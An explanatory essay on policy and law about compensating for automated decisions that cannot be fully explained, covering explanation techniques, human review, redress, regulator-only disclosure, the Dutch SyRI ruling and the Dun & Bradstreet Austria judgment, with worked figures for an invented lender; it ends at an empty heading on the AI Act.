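# Compensating for AI decisions that cannot be fully explained: human review, redress, feedback tools and disclosure to regulators

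## Why some automated decisions cannot be fully explained, and what is offered instead

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or that a human makes without adding real judgement to the software's output. Lenders use such decisions for loan applications, employers for job applications, and public agencies for benefits. Some of these decisions cannot be fully explained, because the model is too complex for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps the workings secret. Regulators and operators (the organisations that use these systems) then turn to other safeguards, called compensatory measures: a human who checks the result, a route for complaints, a channel for reporting faults, or detailed disclosure to a public authority alone. How well these measures can replace an explanation depends a good deal on why the explanation is missing.

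Arkansas ran into the problem in 2016, when it tried to save money by using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Until then, a nurse had visited each applicant and set their weekly hours, as The Markup (2020) described. Tammy Dobbs, whose story appears in RealClearHealth's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care?* (2018), has cerebral palsy and depended on those hours for help getting out of bed, going to the bathroom and bathing. The algorithm cut one amputee's hours for having no "foot problems".

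The mistake is obvious to anyone who sees that rule, but almost nobody could see it. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that state officials admitted they did not know how the system worked, and that the people who had written and sold it could not or would not explain it. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed the errors the claimants found and often lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court ordered the state to stop using the system.

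Refusals of new requests can also be hard to explain, as Arkansas's cut to an existing benefit was. Some of the companies whose AI now helps decide on care in six US states have struggled to tell doctors why a treatment was not approved, according to Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*.

### Explanation, transparency, accountability

Here, an explanation is an account a person can understand of why a system gave a particular result. *Explaining the black box* (2020), a European policy paper, points out that law and ethics have no precise definition of explainability. The related term "interpretability" adds to the confusion. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper on how bank and insurance supervisors might treat opaque models, usefully separates the two. Explainability is the extent to which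 someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended refusing a loan. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that output. A decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, is interpretable and therefore explainable. With a large neural network, an analyst may be able to partly explain why it gave an output while understanding very little of how. The US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round, so it is worth checking which convention a contract or guideline follows.

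Both are matters of degree. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable will often be told "to a certain extent". The explainability gap is the part of a system's behaviour that remains unexplained, for whatever reason, to the people who need to understand it.

Transparency is openness about a system to a particular audience, such as the public, the person affected, an auditor or a regulator. Accountability means that the operator has to answer for a decision to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences. Either can exist without the other. An agency can publish its source code and answer to nobody, and a court can make a lender pay for every wrong refusal without understanding the lender's model. Compensatory measures rely on accountability being possible even when a system cannot be fully explained.

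### Complexity and secrecy

In a simple scoring model, each input has one weight, so a clerk can show the applicant how the score was calculated. A deep neural network passes the same inputs through layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that interact in non-linear ways, so the effect of income depends on debt, the age of the account and every other input. GPT-3, an early large language model, had 175 billion parameters, and its engineers could not understand its output by reading them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time.

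Reading the code does not help much either. Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that bias from the training data may not show up in the list of variables or their weights, and that a model can rely on a seemingly neutral variable that stands in for race or sex.

Secrecy can also prevent an explanation, even when the model is simple. Vendors protect their trade secrets, and fraud teams withhold their rules so that fraudsters cannot work around them. Often the operator lacks the information too. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the responding firms only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had built it. Yoo points to a legal obstacle in the United States, where the Supreme Court has held that the government may owe a company compensation if it passes on trade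 secrets the company gave it. In the EU, the Court of Justice's 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment leaves it to a supervisory authority (a public body with power to investigate operators and order changes) or a court to weigh a claimed trade secret against the person's right to information.

Secrecy is a choice, so a court can override it or make an exception for a single reader, but no court order can make a neural network understandable. An operator who says "we cannot explain this" should therefore have to say whether the barrier is secrecy or complexity, since letting a regulator inspect the system removes only secrecy. The Arkansas case suggests a third barrier that is easier to fix than either. The agency had bought a tool without acquiring the knowledge to question it.

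### What SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations provide

Engineers have built techniques for explaining the outputs of models that nobody can interpret. These techniques work from outside the model, after it has given its output. Three are common, and an example with invented numbers shows what each one provides. Suppose a credit model puts a typical applicant's risk of default at 10%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. One applicant, with a low income and a high debt, scores 30%. With a typical debt and the same low income, the applicant would score 16%. With a typical income and the same high debt, the score would be 14%.

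SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) splits the 20-point difference between this applicant and the typical one among the inputs. Using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, it switches the inputs from typical to actual values in every possible order and assigns each input its average effect. Low income adds 6 points if switched first (10 to 16) and 16 points if switched second (14 to 30), so its share is 11. High debt adds 4 points if switched first and 14 if switched second, so its share is 9. The shares always add up to the full difference, here 20.

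The combination of income and debt caused the refusal. Neither alone would have done so, since 16 and 14 are both under the limit. The method divided the effect of the combination equally between the two factors, so the applicant who reads "income 11, debt 9" may well conclude that income by itself was the main cause. The shares also depend on who counts as typical, so a different reference group gives a different explanation of the same refusal. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to try, so software often estimates the shares from a sample.

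LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the model, and fits a simpler model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simpler model's weights for each factor serve as the explanation. This works if the real model behaves smoothly around that applicant, but if its output changes abruptly there, the simpler model misrepresents it. The alterations are usually random, so two runs can rank the factors differently. An analyst also has to choose how quickly the weight given to copies falls as they differ more from the original.

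Pérez-Cruz and colleagues review research on the problems with such techniques. Tiny changes in the input can produce very different explanations. A wrong explanation can look plausible, and researchers have shown that a model's designer can manipulate what the explanation shows. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, so an operator who buys an explanation tool can't look up its error rate. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025), an opinion piece by a biomedical ethicist, concludes that after-the-fact explanations are too unreliable a basis for overturning unfair decisions, and that the law should limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models.

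That seems right about SHAP and LIME if they stand alone, but too harsh on the counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the person's data would have changed the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example "Your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower." Anyone with access to the model can test this claim by entering the lower debt. Counterfactual explanations also suit laypeople, which many techniques do not. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) warned in its *TechDispatch on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that efforts at explainability often serve AI researchers better than the intended users.

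A true counterfactual can still mislead. The lender could tell the applicant above "with a typical income you would have had the loan" or "with a typical debt you would have had the loan". Both are correct, and the lender chooses which one to give. Neither shows how the model weighs any factor, and either may be false next month if the lender retrains the model. If the model uses a factor it should not, a counterfactual about debt will draw the applicant's attention away from that problem.

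A language model will write down reasons for a decision on request, but it generates its explanation of a refusal by the same process as the refusal, drawing one fragment of text at a time from a set of likely candidates. Nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation that produced the decision. Even when the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the answer may have depended on something in the file that is missing from the reasoning, such as a postcode. To find out whether the postcode mattered, the operator has to change it and rerun the case several times, because the same input can yield different outputs.

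### The measures, and where the idea came from

Four compensatory measures recur in law and guidance. Human review takes place before a decision takes effect (prior review) or afterwards, when the affected person asks for the decision to be reconsidered (review on request). Redress is the correction, compensation or other remedy that a person can get for a wrong decision, from the operator or an outside body. A feedback tool lets people report problems and supplies information for monitoring, but does not by itself oblige anyone to decide the reporter's case. In regulator-only disclosure, the operator gives a supervisory authority or court details of the system that it withholds from the public and the affected person.

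Much of this had been described before public offices began using machine learning. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) discussed benefit systems whose programmers had changed the rules while translating them into code. Colorado's system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, a question no law required. Citron argued that ordinary hearings could not deal with such errors, partly because American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing its cost against its benefit. The cost of examining a computer system seems excessive when one claimant's food stamps are at stake, even if fixing the system would prevent errors in thousands of other cases. Hearing officers also tended to presume the computer was right, a form of automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

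Citron proposed audit trails that record the facts and rules behind every small step of a decision. Citron also proposed training hearing officers, requiring them to explain in detail why they relied on the system, testing the system before launch and after every policy change, and publishing its source code. Citron claimed only that such quality control could "partially replace" what automation had taken out of the hearing. The audit trail, the main remedy, suits software that applies written rules, but a neural network has no such rules to record.

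Citron wanted the code made public, but Pasquale's *Beyond Innovation and Competition* (2010) proposed monitoring open "just to the relevant regulators", an approach that became known as qualified transparency. The paper was about search engines and internet carriers, not decisions on individuals, and its model was the US court that oversees intelligence surveillance in secret. Pasquale worried that neither of the two American agencies concerned seemed to have the capacity to understand what it would be monitoring, a concern that also applies to credit and benefits.

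By 2019, official guidance had accepted that AI decisions cannot always be explained. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) reports on guidelines from an independent group set up by the European Commission. For "black box" cases, the group called for "other explicability measures", including traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. The group said that how much explanation is needed should depend on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

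Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) followed in January 2020 with a framework that its *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) described as "accountability-based". Where explaining a system is impractical, PDPC suggested that organisations document its repeatability (whether it gives the same result in the same situation) and test whether changing a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, changes the decision. It accepted that organisations may have good reason to withhold details of fraud or money-laundering detection, and noted that auditors can examine a system without making its secrets public.

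Repeatability is a somewhat questionable substitute for an explanation, because a system can apply a senseless rule consistently. For example, a rule that cuts care for every amputee because they have no foot problems is perfectly repeatable. Consistency does rule out arbitrary differences between similar cases, which has some value to a person who suspects favouritism.

### An invented lender

The measures differ in how many people they reach, as an example with invented figures shows. A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 loan applications a year, and its software automatically refuses 30,000 of them. Of those refusals, 3,000 are wrong, meaning that the applicant, on correct facts, met the lender's own criteria.

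One refusal in ten is therefore wrong, which amounts to 3% of all applications. The lender refuses about 82 applications a day, eight of them wrongly, and has no list of the 3,000 wrong refusals it makes in a year.

If the lender attaches a SHAP breakdown to every refusal, the 27,000 people it rightly refused and the 3,000 it wrongly refused all get the same kind of letter, and the shares add up in every one. Some of the 3,000 will spot an error because their letter mentions a debt they repaid years ago. Others were refused because the model weighed accurate data badly, and their letters contain nothing they could recognise as a mistake. To find those cases, someone has to reassess the application or examine many refusals together.

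## Deciding whether an unexplainable system may be used, and with which safeguards

Reassessing refusals costs money, so the lender should first find out whether it needs a model whose refusals are so hard to check. An operator can decide whether to use such a model in four steps: compare it with a simpler one, test any claim that its workings must stay secret, find out who lacks which explanation, and choose safeguards for the errors it expects. Even after these steps, the operator may still doubt whether safeguards can replace an explanation.

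### Comparing the model with a simpler one

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models rather than trying to explain black boxes. Part of her argument is that if an explanation matched a lender's black box on every applicant, the lender could use the explanation instead. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some applicants, who cannot tell that it is wrong about them.

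Rudin also cites evidence from COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin and colleagues found a set of three if-then rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, that predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS. Anyone can read those rules, so people who think a court should ignore a defendant's sex can see where the rules use it and object. In *Reclaiming transparency*, a critique of the draft EU AI Act, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) add that interpretable models take considerable expertise to build but are easier to check for bias and false assumptions.

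Rudin makes this claim about data with meaningful, labelled columns, such as income or past offences. Photographs and free text are different, and Busuioc and colleagues concede that opaque models clearly do better in some domains. A motor insurer cannot estimate repair costs from photographs with three rules, for example. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a ban on complex models could stop banks and insurers managing risk well, though they also cite a Canadian supervisor's report that complex models do not always predict better. The dispute is therefore mostly about particular uses, and an operator can settle it for its own use by running a test.

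Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors make developers justify a complex model by showing how much it outperforms simpler "challenger" models, including on inputs that differ substantially from one another. The operator has an interest in building a weak challenger, so someone other than the complex model's developer should build it.

Suppose the invented lender would wrongly refuse 3,200 people a year with a points-based scorecard of a dozen inputs and 3,000 with the complex model, and that both would make the same number of wrong approvals. The complex model would then spare 200 people a year, or 0.2% of applicants, from a wrong refusal.

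Measuring a gain this small takes a large sample. Suppose the two models disagree on 2% of applications. In a test on 5,000 applications, they disagree on 100, and a gain of 0.2% means that the complex model is right on 55 of those and the scorecard on 45. Tossing a coin 100 times gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With 20,000 applications, the split is 220 to 180, and 400 coin tosses give one at least that uneven about one time in twenty. A 0.2% improvement in a test on 5,000 applications is therefore weak evidence that the complex model is better.

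The lender also needs trained staff to assess the test files from scratch so that it can tell which model was right. Repayment records are not enough, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Even if the complex model's gain of 200 people is real, it has to be weighed against the errors applicants could correct using the scorecard's reasons, since a scorecard refusal can come with the true calculation. If one in sixteen of the 3,200 people wrongly refused by the scorecard used it to get the refusal overturned, and nobody managed this with the complex model's letters, both models would leave 3,000 people wrongly refused. If 90 people managed it with the complex model's letters, 290 people, or one in eleven, would have to manage it with the scorecard's for the totals to match. An operator who wants to defend the complex model therefore needs to know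 how many errors people actually correct under each model, as well as how accurate each model is.

A middle way is to use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), guidance to national supervisors from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, mentions this option. The lender could let the scorecard decide and have staff review every refusal that the complex model would have approved. On the figures above, staff would review 1,100 files a year, or three a day, and each applicant would still get a decision that someone can explain.

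### Testing the claim to secrecy

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

An operator should have to meet these conditions for each item separately, because "the algorithm" covers several things. A lender's use of income and debt is no secret, since every lender counts them. The exact weights may well meet the conditions. If the vendor listed the less obvious inputs in a sales brochure, it has not kept them secret. The error rate is not public, but learning that the model refuses 4% of the people it should accept would hardly help a competitor build a better one.

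The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) doubt, in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, that secrecy deserves much protection here even when the conditions hold. Secrecy is usually justified as a reward for investment that lasts until competitors take the product apart or arrive at the same idea themselves. Competitors can do neither with a decision system, because its results are scattered among thousands of applicants and often only the operator has the data needed to build a rival. The justification is even weaker when a public agency writes its own model, because the agency has no competitors, or when it pays a vendor for a custom one, because the contract already covers the development cost.

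Operators also worry about gaming, meaning that people who know a rule will satisfy it without deserving the result. Cofone and Strandburg argue that serious gaming can occur only when four conditions hold together: the rule relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the operator wants to know, the operator discloses something people can change, changing it is worthwhile for them, and the change improves their result without making them any more eligible.

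An applicant who pays off a credit card after learning that the model counts debt has become a better borrower, which is what the lender wanted. Nobody can change their age or a past default. If the model favours people who apply during office hours because they have tended to repay, anyone who knows this can game it by applying at noon, but the lender ought to drop such a bad variable anyway. Busuioc and colleagues give the real example of water use as a sign of benefit fraud. Fraud teams have a stronger case for secrecy than lenders. If claimants know that checks start at €5,000, some will ask for €4,990. This justifies hiding the threshold, but not the kinds of data the team uses.

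An outsider can rarely tell whether an operator's worry is sincere. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts for another person but knows more and has different interests, such as a garage that both diagnoses a car and sells the repair. In their account, the public is the principal and operators are its agents. They include private lenders because the law requires lenders to decide without discrimination. An operator saves money by tolerating errors that harm other people, which gives it a reason to hide that it tolerates them.

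One proposed test is based on the system's error profile, meaning how many eligible people it turns away, how many ineligible people it accepts, and how both figures differ between groups. If both kinds of error are rare in every group, the operator has probably done its job, and how much it discloses can depend on concerns about secrecy or gaming. If both are common, the operator must justify using the system. In between, if one kind of error is much more common than the other, or if error rates differ between groups, the operator is presumed to owe further disclosure but can rebut that presumption. For example, a food stamp agency could show that it deliberately makes more wrong awards than wrong denials because denying food to a family that needs it does more harm.

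Suppose that 700 of the invented lender's 70,000 approvals were also wrong. Then 72,300 applicants were eligible, and the lender refused 3,000 of them, or 4.1%. If the eligible applicants fall into two groups, the lender might have wrongly refused 1,600 of 59,000 in the larger group (2.7%) and 1,400 of 13,300 in the smaller one (10.5%). The smaller group's rate does not look acceptable, even though the overall rate does. Under this test, the lender would have to explain the difference and disclose enough for others to judge the explanation. Publishing these figures would not reveal the model's weights or help anyone game it.

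The test has two weaknesses. First, the operator is the party under suspicion and usually calculates the error profile itself, so someone else needs to reassess a sample of files. Second, a good error profile cannot rule out that the system uses an unlawful criterion. An insurer might price accurately by using a characteristic that the law forbids it to use, and its low error rate would then be a reason to examine the system more closely.

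### Finding out who lacks the explanation

Before choosing safeguards, the operator has to determine whether its explainability gap comes from complexity, from secrecy or from a vendor that has not passed the explanation on. The operator can test this by asking its own analyst, under a duty of confidentiality, to explain one real refusal. If the analyst can, the cause is secrecy. If only the vendor's engineer can, the operator lacks information that it could have bought. If neither can, the cause is complexity.

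If applicants can't get an explanation because the lender keeps its scorecard secret, the lender can disclose the scorecard's weights to an independent supervisory authority alone. The authority can then work out why the lender refused any applicant and whether the reason was lawful, though the applicant still won't know it.

With a neural network, the authority's staff gain no such understanding. They can test the model on altered applications and inspect the training data, which is valuable, but a lender that hands over its model has not shown that anybody understands it.

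The vendor gap is the easiest to close if the operator acts before signing the contract. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), lists suitable contract terms, including transparency about the model's design and the sources of its training data, regular independent audits, performance monitoring, and a defined process for updating and retraining the model. EIOPA says that the insurer remains responsible for a system it bought, and that if the vendor's intellectual property limits what it will disclose, the insurer should reduce the risk through contract clauses, external audits or its own testing.

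Financial supervisors disagree about what should happen if the vendor still refuses. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, US guidance lets a bank rely more on testing a vendor's model from outside, and Japan's accepts validation based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and considers a model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. The stricter rule seems better for decisions about individuals, if only because it gives the operator a reason to drop the vendor. The Netherlands Court of Auditors, quoted by Busuioc and colleagues, found that some ministries knew little about the algorithms they had outsourced and referred questions about quality to the supplier.

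One gap can hide another. A lender may get past a vendor's secrecy and find that the vendor does not understand the model either. Cofone and Strandburg point out that an operator may also prefer an opaque technique because it provides cover, so an operator who says nobody can explain the system should return to the comparison with a simpler model.

### Matching the safeguards to the errors

Different safeguards catch different errors. The table sets this out for the invented lender.

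| Error | What it looks like | Safeguards that can catch it | Safeguards that tend to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated mistake | The lender has merged the files of two people with the same name | Telling applicants which data the lender used; review on request; redress | Regulator-only disclosure; average error rates |
| Pattern against a group | The lender wrongly refuses 10.5% of eligible people in one group and 2.7% in another | Error rates by group; feedback tools that collect reports; an authority's audit | Prior review or complaints that take one file at a time |
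| Unlawful criterion | Postcode stands in for ethnic origin | Changing the input and rerunning cases; inspection of the model and its data by an authority or court | Repeatability tests; a reviewer who sees only the score |
| Unstable output | The same file gets a refusal on Monday and an approval on Tuesday | Repeated runs; monitoring; an automatic stop when results drift | Review of single cases; a one-off audit before launch |

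A complaints desk is a reasonable safeguard against a merged file, because the customer can recognise the error. It is not enough for a skewed model, because a customer who has been overcharged can't see that anything is wrong, and if one complains anyway, the handler sees a single plausible file. An operator that reads only the first row will miss this and think a complaints desk is enough. EIOPA comes close to the same view when it says that insurers' existing complaints procedures would normally suffice for customers harmed by an AI system.

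Disclosure only to regulators has the opposite weakness. An authority testing the model could find the postcode problem in an afternoon but would never notice that two people's files had been merged. A lender that combines this disclosure with review on request covers both errors, but still misses unstable outputs unless it runs the same files repeatedly, a check that matters most for language models.

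Safeguards also need to check for harm more often when it accumulates quickly. If the smaller group loses 1,400 loans a year, an annual audit may find the pattern only after 1,400 people have gone without. A monthly check by group could find it after about 117. The lender could probably tell that number from chance, because about 1,108 eligible people in that group apply in an average month, and at the larger group's rate it would wrongly refuse 30 of them. However, it would have to reassess enough of the month's refusals to know which were wrong.

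### Conditions for an "explainability waiver"

Financial supervisors have considered when to accept a gap that remains after these steps. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a circular problem in the supervisors' existing rules on model risk. A model that nobody can explain gets a higher risk rating and so faces stricter requirements, some of which amount to explaining the model. Read strictly, the rules exclude some models however well they perform.

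Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose an explainability waiver. A supervisor would let a bank or insurer use a complex model that falls short of the normal explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler, more traditional models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is.

The firm would then have to add safeguards, including continuous monitoring of the model's output and frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether its results are stable and repeatable. The supervisor could also require stronger risk management, better data control and more human oversight. Circuit breakers would halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. Where the model could do serious harm to customers or the firm, the firm would have to be ready to stop using it quickly if a flaw appeared,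 which in practice means keeping a working alternative.

This proposal comes from four authors at a research and training body for supervisors, and it gives banks no rights. It also doesn't define "significantly better", which could mean a result that is unlikely to be due to chance, or one large enough to matter to customers. With only a 0.2% gain from 5,000 files, the invented lender would fail on either reading. With 20,000 files, it might meet the statistical reading but would still struggle to justify a waiver for a gain of 200 people a year. A supervisor who adopts the idea should set the required margin before seeing the test results.

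The insurance supervisors reach a similar position with looser conditions. IAIS says that some systems for processing images, text or video are inherently hard to explain, but that, given their benefits, insurers can compensate with measures such as human oversight or data management. EIOPA uses the same examples and adds that there must be no suitable alternative. This condition matters because almost any system has benefits, and only EIOPA's wording makes the insurer look for a simpler system. Elsewhere in its guidance, as summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, IAIS does suggest that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools are too limited.

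Both bodies tell supervisors to judge the safeguards together, and EIOPA expects insurers to be able to give authorities and auditors a comprehensive account of how the system works, even if customers receive a simpler explanation. Its opinion interprets existing insurance law and does not cover systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as those that set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An insurer would therefore be wrong to cite it as permission to use an opaque model that decides who gets health cover.

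### Can safeguards replace an explanation?

All three sets of advice rely on the same argument, which is easier to judge when its premises stand apart:

1. Nobody can close the explainability gap at a reasonable cost.
2. People want an explanation for certain purposes, such as catching mistakes, exposing unlawful criteria and holding the operator to account.
3. Human review, redress, feedback tools and disclosure to a regulator can serve those purposes without an explanation.
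4. Someone independent can check that they do.
5. So the operator may use the system.

The claim that nobody can close the explanation gap is wrong more often than operators admit. A scorecard may do nearly as well as the model, the missing information may not really be a trade secret, or a better contract would have obtained it. Whether the cost of closing the gap is reasonable also depends on whose losses are counted, since the lender pays to rebuild its model, while the people it wrongly refuses bear the losses if it doesn't.

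The list of purposes is incomplete. A refused applicant also wants to know what to do differently next time, which auditing does not tell them. People may also be owed reasons because someone with power over them has made a decision about them. That claim is strongest against the state, since administrative law commonly requires public bodies to give reasons and citizens cannot choose another tax office. It is weaker against a lender, though a person who needs a home and has only one offer of credit may feel just as dependent on the lender.

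The case for using an unexplainable system depends mostly on whether safeguards can work without an explanation. IAIS suggests human oversight as a way to compensate for low explainability, but later in the same paper warns that limited access to the code and training data of bought-in systems can undermine that oversight. For such systems, it suggests limits on inputs and outputs, backup systems, and "kill switches" that stop the system under preset conditions. These measures can contain a failure, but they cannot show whether one applicant's refusal was right.

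A reviewer can check a decision without an explanation when there is another way to find the right answer. The lender's staff can judge an application against the lender's own criteria without looking at the model's score. If they disagree with the model, they have found an error without knowing its cause. This doesn't work for predictions. No official can tell from a benefit claimant's file that the person will not commit fraud next year, so a reviewer who wants to question a fraud score has little evidence besides the score itself. Ben Green surveyed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to do what those policies expect of them.

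Busuioc and colleagues dispute the premise about independent checking. They distinguish disclosure, which lets outsiders look for themselves, from communication, in which the owner of a secret describes it. Explanations written by a vendor are communication. Under the draft AI Act, authorities could demand documents, training data and sometimes source code, but they had to keep what they learned confidential and relied largely on providers to report problems. Busuioc and colleagues fear that this excludes the journalists, researchers and campaigners who usually raise the alarm. They argue that once the law accepts black boxes with safeguards, public bodies have no reason to stop buying them, and secrecy spreads.

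In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. People who tried to challenge the system were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs.

The best reply is that when a system can't be explained because it is too complex, publishing the code wouldn't produce an explanation, while tests, audits and complaints give the public more information than it would otherwise have. Busuioc and colleagues themselves accept that an opaque model may sometimes be unavoidable, and then ask for safeguards, including publication of its source code. Safeguards can also be public. Cofone and Strandburg suggest publishing error rates while showing the code only to regulators, which would give journalists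 a figure to question without giving competitors the model. The final AI Act of 2024 also answers part of the objection by letting anyone who believes its rules have been broken complain to an authority, though it kept the duty of confidentiality.

The reply is much less convincing when a system is unexplained because its workings are kept secret, especially in government. An agency can buy a model outright, build its own or refuse vendors who won't allow disclosure, as Busuioc and colleagues recommend. If it could explain its decisions but prefers not to, it is asking people to accept safeguards in place of explanations it could give.

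The District Court of The Hague decided such a case on 5 February 2020. Civil society groups had sued the Dutch state over SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked government data on tax, benefits, work, housing and other matters to find people who might be committing fraud. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, because people might then adjust their behaviour. It said that the system used a simple decision tree, so by its own account the model was not too complex to explain.

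SyRI had several safeguards. Officials replaced names with codes before the data were first matched. A unit of the labour inspectorate then analysed the flagged cases before anyone received a report. Staff had a duty of confidentiality, and the law set deadlines for deleting data. A flag had no legal effect until an official had investigated.

The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it could not verify which facts raised a person's risk or how the decision tree worked. The law also did not require the state to tell people that it had flagged them, or an independent body to examine each project beforehand. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and without knowing the risk indicators, the court could not tell whether the safeguards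 protected adequately against discrimination.

Most of SyRI's safeguards could not reveal a bad indicator. Replacing names with codes protects people from prying officials, and deletion deadlines limit how long a mistake stays on file. The investigation that followed a flag could clear an innocent person, but the state would still have investigated them. The government did not appeal the ruling, and SyRI went out of use.

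## What the affected person must still be told

The law behind SyRI let the state flag people without telling them, so most could not object. A refused loan applicant knows about the refusal, but without reasons can do little more than ask the lender to look again. Review on request, complaints and compensation claims all start with a person objecting, so they work badly when that person does not know what to object to.

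Suppose that 1,000 of the invented lender's 3,000 wrong refusals come from a factual mistake the applicant would recognise, such as a merged file, and the other 2,000 come from accurate data that the model weighed badly. If the lender gives no reasons and 5% of refused applicants ask for a review anyway, staff reopen 1,500 files, of which 150 contain a wrong refusal. If the lender tells applicants which facts it used, perhaps half of the 1,000 will spot the mistake and ask for a review. If 5% of the refused applicants outside that group also ask, staff reopen 1,950 files, of which 600 contain a wrong refusal. Reviewers then have 30% more work and a chance to correct four times as many errors.

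### The refused phone contract

The leading EU case on what people must be able to learn is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone company refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month mobile phone contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. It refused because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK not creditworthy enough.

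CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when legislation authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A scoring company can owe this information even when another firm refuses the customer, because the Court had held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm receiving it draws strongly on it.

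The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had scored CK, and the company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not enable CK to understand the score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

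CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell CK. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check these, the expert also wanted a list of other scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's.

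The Vienna court also noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, yet the phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month. If the actual assessment was different, Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a clear and simple but false account of it.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK had first won. It started with the wording, which varies between languages. The Dutch version requires useful information, the Romanian requires relevant information, and the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right, which for automated decisions is mainly to let people express their view and contest the result. The Court reasoned that people cannot fully use those rights without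 first understanding the reasons for a decision, and so found that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation".

The explanation has to describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty, because few people could follow either. The duty applies however complex the system is, so a company that uses a neural network can't answer a request by saying that nobody understands neural networks.

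The Court did offer such operators a way to comply. For a credit profile, it said, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An operator can produce this counterfactual explanation by rerunning the model with changed data, without knowing how the model works inside. But the Court left the decision to the Vienna court and was discussing profiling of this kind, so one sentence about debt may not always be enough.

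On the good score, the Court said CK could use the right of access to obtain the profile the phone company had received. If that profile differed from the one based on "equal weighting", Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

The judgment is weaker on verification. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to check that it is true, and the expert's list was designed to allow that check. The Court of Justice answered that the company must explain intelligibly what it "actually applied". An applicant can usually judge whether an explanation such as "equal weighting" is intelligible, but not whether it is true. Someone with access to the system has to test that, and it could be the supervisory authority or court that weighs a claimed trade secret.

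### What the AI Act adds

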